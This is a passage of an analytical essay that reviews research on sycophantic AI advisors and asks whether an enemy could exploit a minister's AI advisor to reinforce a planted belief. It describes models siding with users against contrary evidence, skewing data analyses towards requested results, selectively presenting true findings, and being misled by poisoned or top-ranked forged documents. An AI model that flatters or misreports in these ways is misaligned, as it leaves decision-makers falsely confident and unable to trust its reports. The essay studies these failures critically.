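An advisor that relies on stored notes may also miss its leader's changes of mind. Xiang and colleagues included users who had changed a preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on the old preference 16 percent of the time when it had the whole dialogue, and 49 percent of the time when it used one memory system, LightMem. If beliefs behave like preferences here, an advisor might keep affirming the minister's belief about the north after the minister had begun to doubt it, which would help the enemy more than an advisor that kept up with the change.

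Together, these studies make the second premise the easiest of the four to accept for a minister who uses the advisor personally and often. The premise is weaker for an office where different aides write short, separate requests.

### Human staff do this too

Leaders had yes-men long before they had language models, so an AI advisor may not change anything. An April 2026 article in Small Wars Journal counts the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba among the disasters in which leaders and organisations suppressed the critical thinking they knew they needed. If the minister's aides already repeat the minister's views, the enemy could always safely ignore the aides.

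In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast shows why even able and well-paid staff may behave this way. The paper describes a firm that can't measure a worker's performance objectively and relies on a supervisor's judgement. The firm rewards good reports to get the worker to investigate a question properly. But the supervisor can judge a report only by comparing it with their own opinion, so the worker earns more by reporting what the supervisor probably thinks.

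Suppose an aide has studied the file and gives the south a 70 percent chance. Ministers' expectations are right 60 percent of the time, and this minister rewards reports that match the minister's own view. If the aide doesn't know that view, the aide does best by honestly reporting the south, because the minister has a 54 percent chance of also expecting it (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Then the aide hears that the minister expects the north. This is weak evidence for the north, and the aide should lower the estimate for the south to 61 percent. But only a report of "north" will be rewarded, so the aide reports the north while believing that the south is more likely.

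As with an AI advisor, the distortion begins when the minister's belief becomes known. Even a minister who isn't vain and sincerely wants the truth will cause it by taking disagreement as a sign of careless work.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to drop incentive pay so that their workers stay honest, and that the urge to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions. Centralisation would help the minister's enemy by giving more weight to the one belief the enemy has tried to influence.

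Economists disagree about how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, replies that yes-men are mainly a problem of government, because firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. If Block is right, the problem is unlikely to correct itself in the defence ministry.

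Staff may also be sincere. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models organisations in which people choose how to interpret bad news, and finds that denial is contagious when it harms others. If colleagues' denial worsens an aide's prospects, those prospects become more painful to face, so the aide has more reason to deny them too. Such an aide isn't hiding a better forecast, so a contract that rewards honesty wouldn't reveal one.

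Preference tuning resembles Prendergast's firm quite closely, with raters in the supervisor's place. But the model finishes most of its training before the minister uses it. An aide conforms to please this minister and would have no reason to conform in an anonymous report. When Shapira and colleagues told models that the user wouldn't see the answer, the user's belief shifted the answers by about as much as before. The minister can change an aide's incentives, but may have no comparable incentive to offer a finished model.

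The number of independent sources also matters. Five aides have different careers, friends and experience, and one of them may be about to retire and willing to speak bluntly. If five offices consult the same model, and the minister's view has reached all five, the model will tend to repeat that view to each of them. In the terms of Jones's Lemma, the minister appears to have five channels but really has about one.

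A leader may also turn to AI because the staff are yes-men. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Xi Jinping doesn't fully trust his commanders' competence, and that this explains both his purges of Chinese generals and his military's embrace of AI, which he hopes will compensate. The Royal Australian Air Force's summary of an article with a similar argument notes that political pressure distorts the data those AI systems depend on. If frightened officers shade their reports towards the leader's view, they give the AI advisor one-sided information. Even an advisor with no sycophancy could then reach the leader's conclusion, and the leader would mistake it for an independent check on the officers.

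The enemy can also rehearse its deception on an AI advisor, which it can't do with the minister's chief of staff. If the ministry uses a commercial model, the enemy can probably buy access to the same one, write the kind of prompt a minister might write, and count how often the answer is north. The rehearsal would be imperfect, because the ministry's version may have different instructions and will certainly have different files, but it would still provide a kind of feedback that earlier deceivers never had about an opponent's staff.

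The ministry can run the same experiment, and it has the real files. It can also choose a model that agrees less than its staff do. Claude Fable 5 hardly moved with users' beliefs in conversation, and few aides to a powerful minister are that independent. Whether the model helps the deceiver therefore depends partly on whom it replaces. The enemy gains little from the model's sycophancy if it replaces aides who always agreed, but far more if the minister now asks the model instead of the one aide who would have said south.

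## Whether models side with the user against contrary evidence

The third premise is that the advisor affirms the leader's belief even when its evidence contradicts that belief. Most tests of sycophancy can't show whether models do this, because the model has only its training to draw on, while the minister's advisor also has a file of reports. Some experiments do give models documents or data that contradict the user. In the one closest to the minister's case, some current models lost no accuracy when the user was wrong, while others lost more than 40 percentage points.

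### Agents that can look up the answer

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models a search tool and small collections of documents. The people and events in the documents were fictional, so no model could know the answers from training. One question was who had written the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one version, the user asked only that question. In another, the user also named the wrong person as the likely author, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The collection contained balanced sets of documents for the right and wrong answers, and the model could search or open documents a total of eight times before it had to answer.

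The table compares the two versions for the nine models with usable results, over about 200 questions each. All figures are percentage points, and a negative number means the model did slightly better when the user was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy lost when the user was wrong | Drop in how often searches returned opposing evidence | Drop in how often the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
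| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |

The user's mistake had no detectable effect on the first three models. This is surprising for Claude Sonnet 5, which readily adopted users' suggestions on Shapira and colleagues' exam questions. Being able to look up the answer may explain the difference, and so may the user's wording. The same model might answer less independently if a minister said "the attack will come in the north" and didn't ask for a check.

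The two GPT-5.6 models mostly went wrong before reading anything that contradicted the user. When the user named the wrong person, Sol opened an opposing document in about a third of the trials, compared with about three-quarters when the user named nobody. After opening one, it never gave the user's wrong answer.

Part of this may come from the search tool, which matched keywords. A model that searched for the name the user had suggested would get documents containing that name, even if it had no tendency to agree. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. But a ministry's search system could work in much the same way. If the minister mentions the north and the advisor searches for "northern offensive", the advisor will find reports about the north and may summarise them fairly. The summary would still reflect what the minister said, because the advisor would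 have searched differently if the minister had said nothing.

Other models opened an opposing document and still gave the user's wrong answer, which is closest to what the third premise claims. MiniMax M2.5 did this in about 45 percent of trials, GLM-5 in 25 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18 percent.

### When the evidence is already in the prompt

The prompt may already contain the relevant evidence, so the model doesn't have to search for it. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report whose expert authors grade their confidence in each claim as low, medium, high or very high. The model had to give the experts' grade. In some conditions, a user disputed the correct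 grade and argued for one near the opposite end of the scale.

The table shows how often four of the models gave the right grade when the user said that other researchers disagreed with it. Each column adds more of the experts' text to the prompt.

| Model | Claim only | Plus summary of the evidence | Plus gaps in the research | Plus reasons for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
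| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

With the claim alone and no pressure, Mistral had been right 52.9 percent of the time and Qwen 50.5 percent, so the appeal to other researchers eliminated nearly all their correct answers. Adding evidence restored many of them, but it made Gemma and Llama less accurate until the last column, where the text normally states the experts' grade. Even then, all four models were wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Some of those errors would have happened without the user's influence, but Koneru and colleagues did find shifts towards the user's view.

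The effect of the research gaps is worrying for intelligence work, because a good intelligence report also has caveats, for instance that a source is new or that cloud covered part of a photograph. If the minister's advisor behaved like Gemma or Llama, these caveats would make it more likely to accept the minister's view. This is only an inference from climate claims and a few fairly small models.

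The experiment also mixes opinion with instruction. Each of the user's challenges ended with "Please rate it accordingly," so a model that changed its answer may have been following that instruction. Botas and colleagues likewise found that models deferred more when a user set a task than when the user asked a question.

### Larger models and more important users

Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the same climate experiment, with only the claim in the prompt and under the appeal to other researchers, Qwen2.5 models scored 0 percent at half a billion parameters, 7.4 percent at 7 billion and 36 percent at 32 billion. But the smallest Gemma model scored 54.2 percent with or without pressure, while models 4 and 15 times its size scored zero. The small model's steady score probably doesn't reflect resistance to pressure, because the experts graded 53.9 percent of the claims "high",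 and a model that always gave that answer would score almost the same.

Xiao and Yu's results for commercial models were similarly mixed. Only the smallest Claude model lost accuracy, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of the two GPT models, did hardly any better than the faster Luna.

The user's authority has a more consistent effect. Yao and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, write that models generally defer more to a wrong claim when the person making it has higher standing, for example a board-certified physician rather than a first-year medical student. None of the experiments described here gave the user a rank like defence minister, but mentioning that office seems unlikely to make a model less deferential.

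Models may also give a user's claim more weight when the user attributes it to another source. Shapira and colleagues compared how models responded when a lookup tool returned a wrong answer and when a user only said that the tool had returned it. Most models shifted nearly as much in the second case. A minister who writes "our satellites show a build-up in the north" may therefore influence the advisor more than one who writes "I expect the north", even if the satellite pictures are not in the file and the minister has misremembered them.

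But models can also side with an authority over the user. In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues had the user endorse one wrong answer and a more credible source, such as a university professor, endorse a different one. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. If the minister's file contained a respected analyst's assessment that the attack would come in the south, this result suggests that a model that changed its answer would be more likely to side with the analyst than with the minister.

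An earlier paper, *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It describes an "authority bias" in systems that retrieve documents, and Koneru and colleagues cite it for the finding that models may give a user's claim too much weight even when the documents contradict it. Shapira and colleagues used newer models and a single sentence that named a credible source and stated its answer. Intelligence rarely comes in that form, so the advisor would have to work out from bridging equipment, fuel deliveries and radio traffic that the attack was coming in the south. A model that readily accepts a professor's answer might still favor the minister's conclusion over its own.

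### What reasoning changes

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which may sometimes help them notice when a user is wrong. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* compared three models with their reasoning modes on and off. When the models had first answered correctly, reasoning made some more likely to adopt the user's error and others less likely. When they had first been uncertain, reasoning made all three more likely to adopt it.

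*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) offers a possible reason. It studies reasoning models that have received a wrong suggestion from a user. It tests whether removing sentences from a model's written reasoning makes the model more likely to reach the right answer. This identifies the sentences where the model commits to the user's answer. In every model tested, the commitment developed during the reasoning and did not simply follow from the prompt. The model could then produce a plausible justification for the mistake.

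A model that starts out unsure has more room to side with the user, since there are respectable arguments on both sides and it can look for the ones that support the user's view. Reading the advisor's reasoning would then do little to protect the minister, who would see a sensible case for the north and no sign that the model had been looking for one.

None of this tests whether reasoning helps a model that has been given good documents. Koneru and colleagues did include models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found that they spread their probabilities more widely over the possible answers than ordinary Qwen models of the same size. They were therefore less certain, which might make them more cautious or just easier to persuade.

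### Analysts with a result to reach

Intelligence analysis involves choosing and interpreting data, and the experiments closest to it come from economics and statistics. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) had 14 models analyse invented data on prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. They had built in price rises in three of six departments, averaging about 4.2 percent across all six by the end of the period. The user asked a model to determine whether mergers raised prices, to show that they did, or to show that they did not. They ran each request 30 times for most models and 15 times for the Gemini models, which cost more.

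The models that analysed the data best under the neutral request often shifted their estimates most when the user wanted a particular result. When the user wanted to show no price rise, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects than under the neutral request. Requests to show a rise tended to inflate the effects. The pattern held when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops and repeated the experiment.

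Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable analyst can see a wider range of defensible ways to analyse the data, and so has more ways to reach the desired result. This seems plausible, but their measure may exaggerate the pattern. They scored stability by how far a model's estimate fell from its neutral estimate, and if the neutral estimate had already missed the price rise, it had little room to fall.

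Wanting to show something is also different from believing it. The experiment better matches the situation of an aide who has to prepare the case for a decision the minister has already made. A minister who sincerely wants to know where the attack will come, by contrast, isn't asking for arguments for the north.

A blog post, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), gives a second-hand account of an experiment on a coding agent, a model that writes and runs its own programs. When the request suggested the user hoped to confirm a hypothesis, the share of verdicts supporting it rose from 10 to 90 percent. The agent reportedly kept the same statistical analysis and changed only which results it presented. If that is right, checking an advisor's calculations would not be enough to find the bias.

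The belief can also come from the system's own instructions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed data from political science, public health, psychology and biology. Agents given personas with opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. The researchers assigned these beliefs, so the agents were not agreeing with a user. But if a defence ministry wrote in its AI advisor's standing instructions that the north is the main threat, the advisor could reach the minister's conclusion even if the minister had not stated it.

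### Models that do correct their users

A deceiver could not safely assume that a model would side with its user against contrary evidence. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked a model for 480 reports on four sets of statistics, with requests that ranged from neutral to extremely one-sided. One set seemed to show an effect that was actually due to the length of the responses in the data. The model described this correctly in all 120 reports on that set, even when pressed to find something significant. It seems to have resisted the pressure to endorse the result because it could see a reason to distrust it.

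When told to be as critical as possible about a real effect, the model wrongly cast doubt on it in 29 of 30 reports, compared with none of 30 after a neutral request. The instructions explicitly told the model to look only for weaknesses, so the result doesn't show what a model would do if it merely heard an opinion. But it does suggest that an advisor asked to find fault with every report of an attack in the south could dismiss good ones.

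Balani and Panda also describe an earlier experiment by Asher and colleagues, in which two coding agents analysed four published datasets that showed little or no effect. The agents kept their estimates stable even when the user openly asked for significant results, but they complied when the user described the same search as a way of exploring uncertainty. A minister who bluntly demands support for the north might therefore meet more resistance than an aide who asks for "the range of reasonable cases for the north".

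The deceiver also needs the advisor to keep agreeing. Suppose the advisor has a 20 percent chance of contradicting the minister in any one session. Over five independent sessions, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 67 percent. The sessions may not be independent, particularly if the system stores what the minister said, so the figure could be much lower. But an advisor that usually sides with the minister is still a risk to a deceiver whose plan takes weeks.

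### Why forecasting skill is not enough

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI bots with professional forecasters on neutral questions, which come with no user's opinion attached.

A bot that could forecast as well as the professionals would have useful information for the minister, whereas disagreement from one that couldn't forecast would be worth little. But a good forecasting score would not show that the minister would hear the forecast.

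Suppose two advisors both give the south a 70 percent chance when nobody has mentioned a belief. The minister then mentions expecting the north, and one advisor stays at 70 percent while the other drops to 40. A forecasting contest with only neutral questions would give both advisors the same score.

There is only weak evidence that more capable models are better at resisting a user's wrong suggestions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises with and without a wrong suggestion in the prompt. Every model did worse with the suggestion, and the size of the drop was only weakly related to how well the model did without it. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best on the plain exercises but became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a plausible wrong solution written by another model. In Allen and Peterson's experiment,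 the more accurate models were often the less stable ones.

A skilled model should be harder to sway when it is rightly sure of an answer. But even a skilled model is often unsure when forecasting, and the user's opinion can change its answer most easily then.

Researchers could give the same bots the same questions, with a user's mistaken expectation added to some of them. The drop in the bots' scores on those questions would show how well they resist the user's error on real forecasts, including the geopolitical ones that most resemble the minister's question.

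### When the evidence itself is false

All of these experiments depend on someone knowing what the evidence should show, but the minister's enemy may have planted some of it. Suppose an advisor has never heard what the minister expects and starts at even odds that the attack will come in the north. The file contains photographs of tanks near the northern border and a report from a trusted agent. The advisor judges the photographs to be three times as likely, and the report twice as likely, if the attack is coming in the north as if it isn't. If the two are independent, the odds of a northern attack become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent.

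The tanks are dummies and the agent works for the enemy, so the advisor is wrong. But it judged the file honestly, and a model with no sycophancy at all would have given the same answer.

Shapira and colleagues found that models adopted a source's answer more often the higher its stated record of accuracy. An advisor ought to treat an honest source this way, but the finding is less reassuring in this case because the same behavior rewards a deceiver who has let a double agent send true reports for months to build up a good record.

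Xiao and Yu also found that resisting the user does not protect a model against misleading documents. In a separate test, the user stated no belief, and the first page of search results listed either the document supporting the wrong answer or the one supporting the right answer first. The model then had two more steps before it had to answer. Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 66 points for MiniMax M2.5 and by 26 points for Claude Opus 5, whose accuracy had not dropped when the user was mistaken.

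When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer if it also opened the right one. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, the order of the documents made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. A deceiver might therefore gain a lot by getting a forged report to the top of the advisor's search results, but much less if the advisor reads the whole file.

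Checking the advisor's answer against its sources would not expose the forgery. *FVA-RAG* (2025), a paper on systems that retrieve documents before answering, points out that such checks can approve an answer because it agrees with "poisoned" evidence. It proposes treating the first answer as a draft and searching for evidence against it. This would help the minister only if the enemy had left some true evidence of the southern attack.

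### The claim about the Iran war

Laboratory experiments can't show what happens in a real headquarters. Srivatsan says that the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel does. In his account, military AI strengthens what an organisation already believes, through a loop with five stages:

1. **Doctrine input.** Planners build assumptions into the system, such as that an adversary's past behaviour predicts its future intentions.
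2. **AI training.** The system learns from historical data that reflect the same assumptions.
3. **Filtered output.** The system produces unlikely but dangerous scenarios, but gives them low confidence scores, puts them in annexes or leaves them out of briefings.
4. **Reinforcement.** Commanders under time pressure accept outputs that match doctrine, which strengthens the original assumptions.
5. **Attention-gating failure.** The system ranks outputs partly by how well they fit the user's intent, so the inconvenient scenarios never reach the person who decides.

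The loop reasonably describes how an organisation could mislead itself, but its first three stages would work the same way whatever a particular commander believed. Sycophancy could enter at the fifth stage, if the system ranks a scenario lower because that commander would dislike it.

Srivatsan cites four incidents from the war as evidence of the loop, but three of them have other explanations. In the first, he writes, American targeting systems identified a primary school in Minab as a military target because they used satellite images taken nine years before the building became a school, so the error came from outdated evidence. In the second, AI systems suggested about 42 targets an hour, too many for people to examine properly, and the humans deferred to the systems. In the third, the tools had given a low probability to Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz and attacking Gulf energy supplies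 because Iran had avoided such measures between 2015 and 2024.

Only the fourth incident directly involves commanders' preferences. Srivatsan says that planning tools "trained on prior Iranian behaviour and aligned with commander preferences" favoured scenarios in which escalation stayed contained, and labelled the alternatives as low confidence. Either the training data or the alignment with commanders could have produced this result. His table of the decision cycle is ambiguous in the same way. For the Hormuz closure, it lists the human input as intelligence suggesting a low probability, followed by an AI that gave the scenario little weight. A tool with no sycophancy would have done the same if it had relied on that intelligence.

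Running the tool on the same file for commanders with opposite expectations would separate the causes. Srivatsan reports no such comparison, and no record of a tool's forecast changing after it was given a commander's opinion. The armed forces that used the tools may have logs that would allow the test, but would probably keep them secret.

The argument also may not apply to every tool Srivatsan discusses, because the research on sycophancy is about language models and his examples include targeting systems that may work quite differently. His article, in the April–June 2026 issue of its journal, describes the war as still going on, so he was relying on early reports.

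## Whether leaders treat an AI's agreement as confirmation

Suppose the advisor has read the file and replied that the attack will come in the north. The more often the advisor would have given the same answer to a minister who was wrong, the less it should raise the minister's confidence. The minister can only guess how often that would happen, and a wrong guess can do serious harm.

The minister starts out 80 percent sure of the north, which is odds of 4 to 1. The minister thinks the advisor agrees 90 percent of the time when the minister is right and 20 percent of the time when the minister is wrong, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. After the advisor agrees, the odds are 4 × 4.5 = 18 to 1, and the minister is about 95 percent sure.

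If the advisor is sycophantic and actually agrees 80 percent of the time when the minister is wrong, the true ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent. The minister feels 95 percent sure, but the advisor's agreement justifies almost no increase in confidence.

The same wrong guess would make the minister give disagreement too much weight. The advisor disagrees 10 percent of the time when the minister is right. The minister thinks it disagrees 80 percent of the time when the minister is wrong, so hearing "south" would multiply the odds that the minister is right by 0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8, lowering them to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. But the advisor actually disagrees with a mistaken minister only 20 percent of the time, so the correct ratio is 0.1 / 0.2 = 1/2, and the odds should fall only to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

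A sycophantic advisor that also makes ordinary mistakes is a poor guide whether it agrees or disagrees. Its disagreement would be strong evidence if it almost never contradicted a minister who was right. If it did so 1 percent of the time instead of 10, its disagreement would lower the probability that the minister is right to 17 percent.

The minister would struggle to discover the error from experience. If the minister is right 80 percent of the time, an advisor with the rates the minister imagines would agree in 76 percent of consultations, while the real advisor agrees in 88 percent. Over ten consultations, the minister would see about nine agreements instead of seven or eight.

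### What agreement does to people

All this assumes that the minister gives the advisor's agreement some weight. In the *Science* study that reported the 49 percent figure, Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States to see how an AI's approval affects users.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as a person in one of four quarrels. Reddit users had blamed that person, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what the person had done, then rated how right they had been on a seven-point scale. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight exchanges. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the AI was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as the opposite.

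People who received the affirming replies rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right. In messages to the other person, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read criticism. The smaller effect in the real conflicts is probably the better guide to how a minister would respond, because those participants were judging their own quarrels, just as a minister would be judging their own belief about the north.

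These experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. The gap of 1.04 points could therefore come from approval making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both. This matters for the fourth premise, which is only about approval. In the minister's calculation, disagreement moved the belief much further than agreement did.

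In a smaller experiment, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026, *What's the Difference?*) gave 81 people eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, participants chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence, heard a recorded AI recommendation, and rated their confidence again. The researchers had arranged for the AI to agree with each participant on exactly four cases, whatever diagnoses the participant chose, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1.

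The AI's agreement raised people's average confidence in their diagnosis from 4.46 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale. After disagreement, average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.42 to 4.34, because opposite changes nearly cancelled out. People abandoned their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of these cases, and were then slightly surer of the new diagnosis than they had been of the old one. Those who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less sure.

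This is close to the fourth premise, in which someone commits to a view, an AI endorses it for no good reason, and the person becomes surer. The participants weren't being foolish, since nobody had told them that the researchers had scripted the advice. But most were young acquaintances of the researchers, a few took part for a slice of pizza, and no patient's health depended on their answers.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, two had instructions to be agreeable, and one had no special instructions. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between the versions.

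They did find that confidence fell more often in discussions with the version that judged claims on their merits (13.9 percent) than with the uninstructed one (3.6 percent). But it fell in 9.7 percent of discussions with the most agreeable version, so doubt did not simply decrease as agreement increased. With only about 50 people for each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The uninstructed version was also not a neutral baseline, because it sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time on tests with two possible answers.

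Participants rated their trust in the version that judged claims on their merits at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the uninstructed version. People in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments also said they were more likely to return to the AI that had taken their side. A minister with a choice of advisors may therefore come to favour the one whose agreement is the weakest evidence that the minister is right.

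### When the advisor chooses the evidence

An advisor also decides which reports to mention, and a minister who gives the advisor's opinion no weight may still treat those reports as evidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must work out the rule behind them. In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two".

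The 557 online participants played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The groups differed in how the AI picked the next sequence:

| How the AI picked sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
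| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| However it liked, with no instructions on this | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group the AI had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8 percent found the rule.

GPT-5.1 without instructions had about the same effect as a version set up to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. They were also more likely to drop out, and 16 percent never gave a final rating, compared with 2 percent of the group whose guesses the AI confirmed. Even if everyone who dropped out had failed, about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule.

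The difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses was smaller, and could be due to chance. One of the paper's examples suggests why contradiction might not help much. The sequence 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by two", but a participant could easily then guess "increases by the same amount each time", which is also wrong. A minister whose advisor argues against the north might likewise replace one mistaken forecast with another.

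Confidence was a bad guide to whether people had found the rule. The group whose guesses the AI contradicted lost an average of 20.6 points of confidence. Those in the group who did not find the rule lost an average of 15.8, so those who did find it must have lost roughly 50. A minister who chose advisors by how confident they made the minister feel would have chosen the wrong ones.

Batista and Griffiths explain the result mathematically. Their imaginary user reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule but doesn't know that the AI is sycophantic. The user names a hypothesis, choosing each with probability equal to their belief in it. The AI replies with the kind of evidence that would turn up if that hypothesis were true, and the user treats it as real. Average belief in each hypothesis across many such users doesn't change, but each user tends to become surer of the hypothesis they named.

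If 100 ministers are each 80 percent sure of the north, about 80 of them name the north and tend to become surer of it, about 20 name the south and tend to move toward it, and their average belief stays at 80 percent. Real ministers would be worse off, because someone 80 percent sure of the north will name it every time. If each reply were as informative as the photograph of the bridging equipment, pointing to the named region with probability 0.8, one reply would raise the average belief to about 85 percent, even though nobody had learned anything about the enemy.

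### Whether it helps to know

Those users did not know that the AI was sycophantic. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates long conversations with users who do not know this and with users who do.

In each round of their model, the user voices an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot has two findings it could report. Each finding has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and may make it up. The user starts out giving each answer a 50 percent chance and updates by Bayes' rule.

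If a user believes the chatbot is impartial, each message raises or lowers the user's odds on the false answer by a factor of 1.5. It takes 12 more misleading messages than truthful ones to move the user from 50 percent to 99 percent confidence in that answer. A minister who starts out 80 percent sure would need only eight more.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users reached 99 percent confidence in the false answer. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic, because those users became certain of whatever they had happened to say first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was clearly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

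Forbidding the chatbot to make things up lowered the danger but did not remove it. With two findings to choose from, the chance that at least one true finding favours the false answer is 64 percent (1 − 0.6²). A ministry's file may contain hundreds of reports, so an advisor looking for a true one that favours the north would nearly always find one.

The informed users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but had to work out from the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. They reached false certainty much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50 percent, the rate fell because the flattery became obvious and the users stopped listening. Informed users were easier to mislead when the chatbot could report only true findings than when it could invent findings, probably because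 selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

In this model, knowing about sycophancy partly protects people, and works best against the most blatant flatterer. A deceiver would get more from an advisor that echoes the minister only occasionally and cites a genuine report each time. But these are simulations with settings that the researchers chose for plausibility, and the simulated users learn about the world only from the chatbot, whereas a minister also has satellites, ambassadors and newspapers.

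Real people may do worse than the ideal user. Chandra and colleagues cite two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but still grew more delusional. Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Their cases are very different from a defence assessment, but they suggest that suspecting flattery doesn't always stop a person from being misled by it.

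### People who ignore the machine

The fourth premise would fail if leaders ignored an AI's view, and some people do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an identification that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer.

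In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of those rounds, about as often as the public (45.1 percent). Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets calibrate their trust in AI better than the public does, and that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

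The high rate of refusal is probably misleading, because the study counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. It analysed 516 of the cadets' rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if it had included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). In many of those rounds, the AI must have endorsed an answer that was already right. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer seems to have counted as rejecting the AI.

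The rates for bad advice look low for a related reason, since the AI was right in about half of the rounds they cover. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. The cadets still did better, but their training in AI may not be the reason. They had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is close to guessing, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

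More importantly for the minister, the study measured whether people changed their answers. People have no reason to change an answer the AI endorses, so the results can't show whether the endorsement made anyone more confident.

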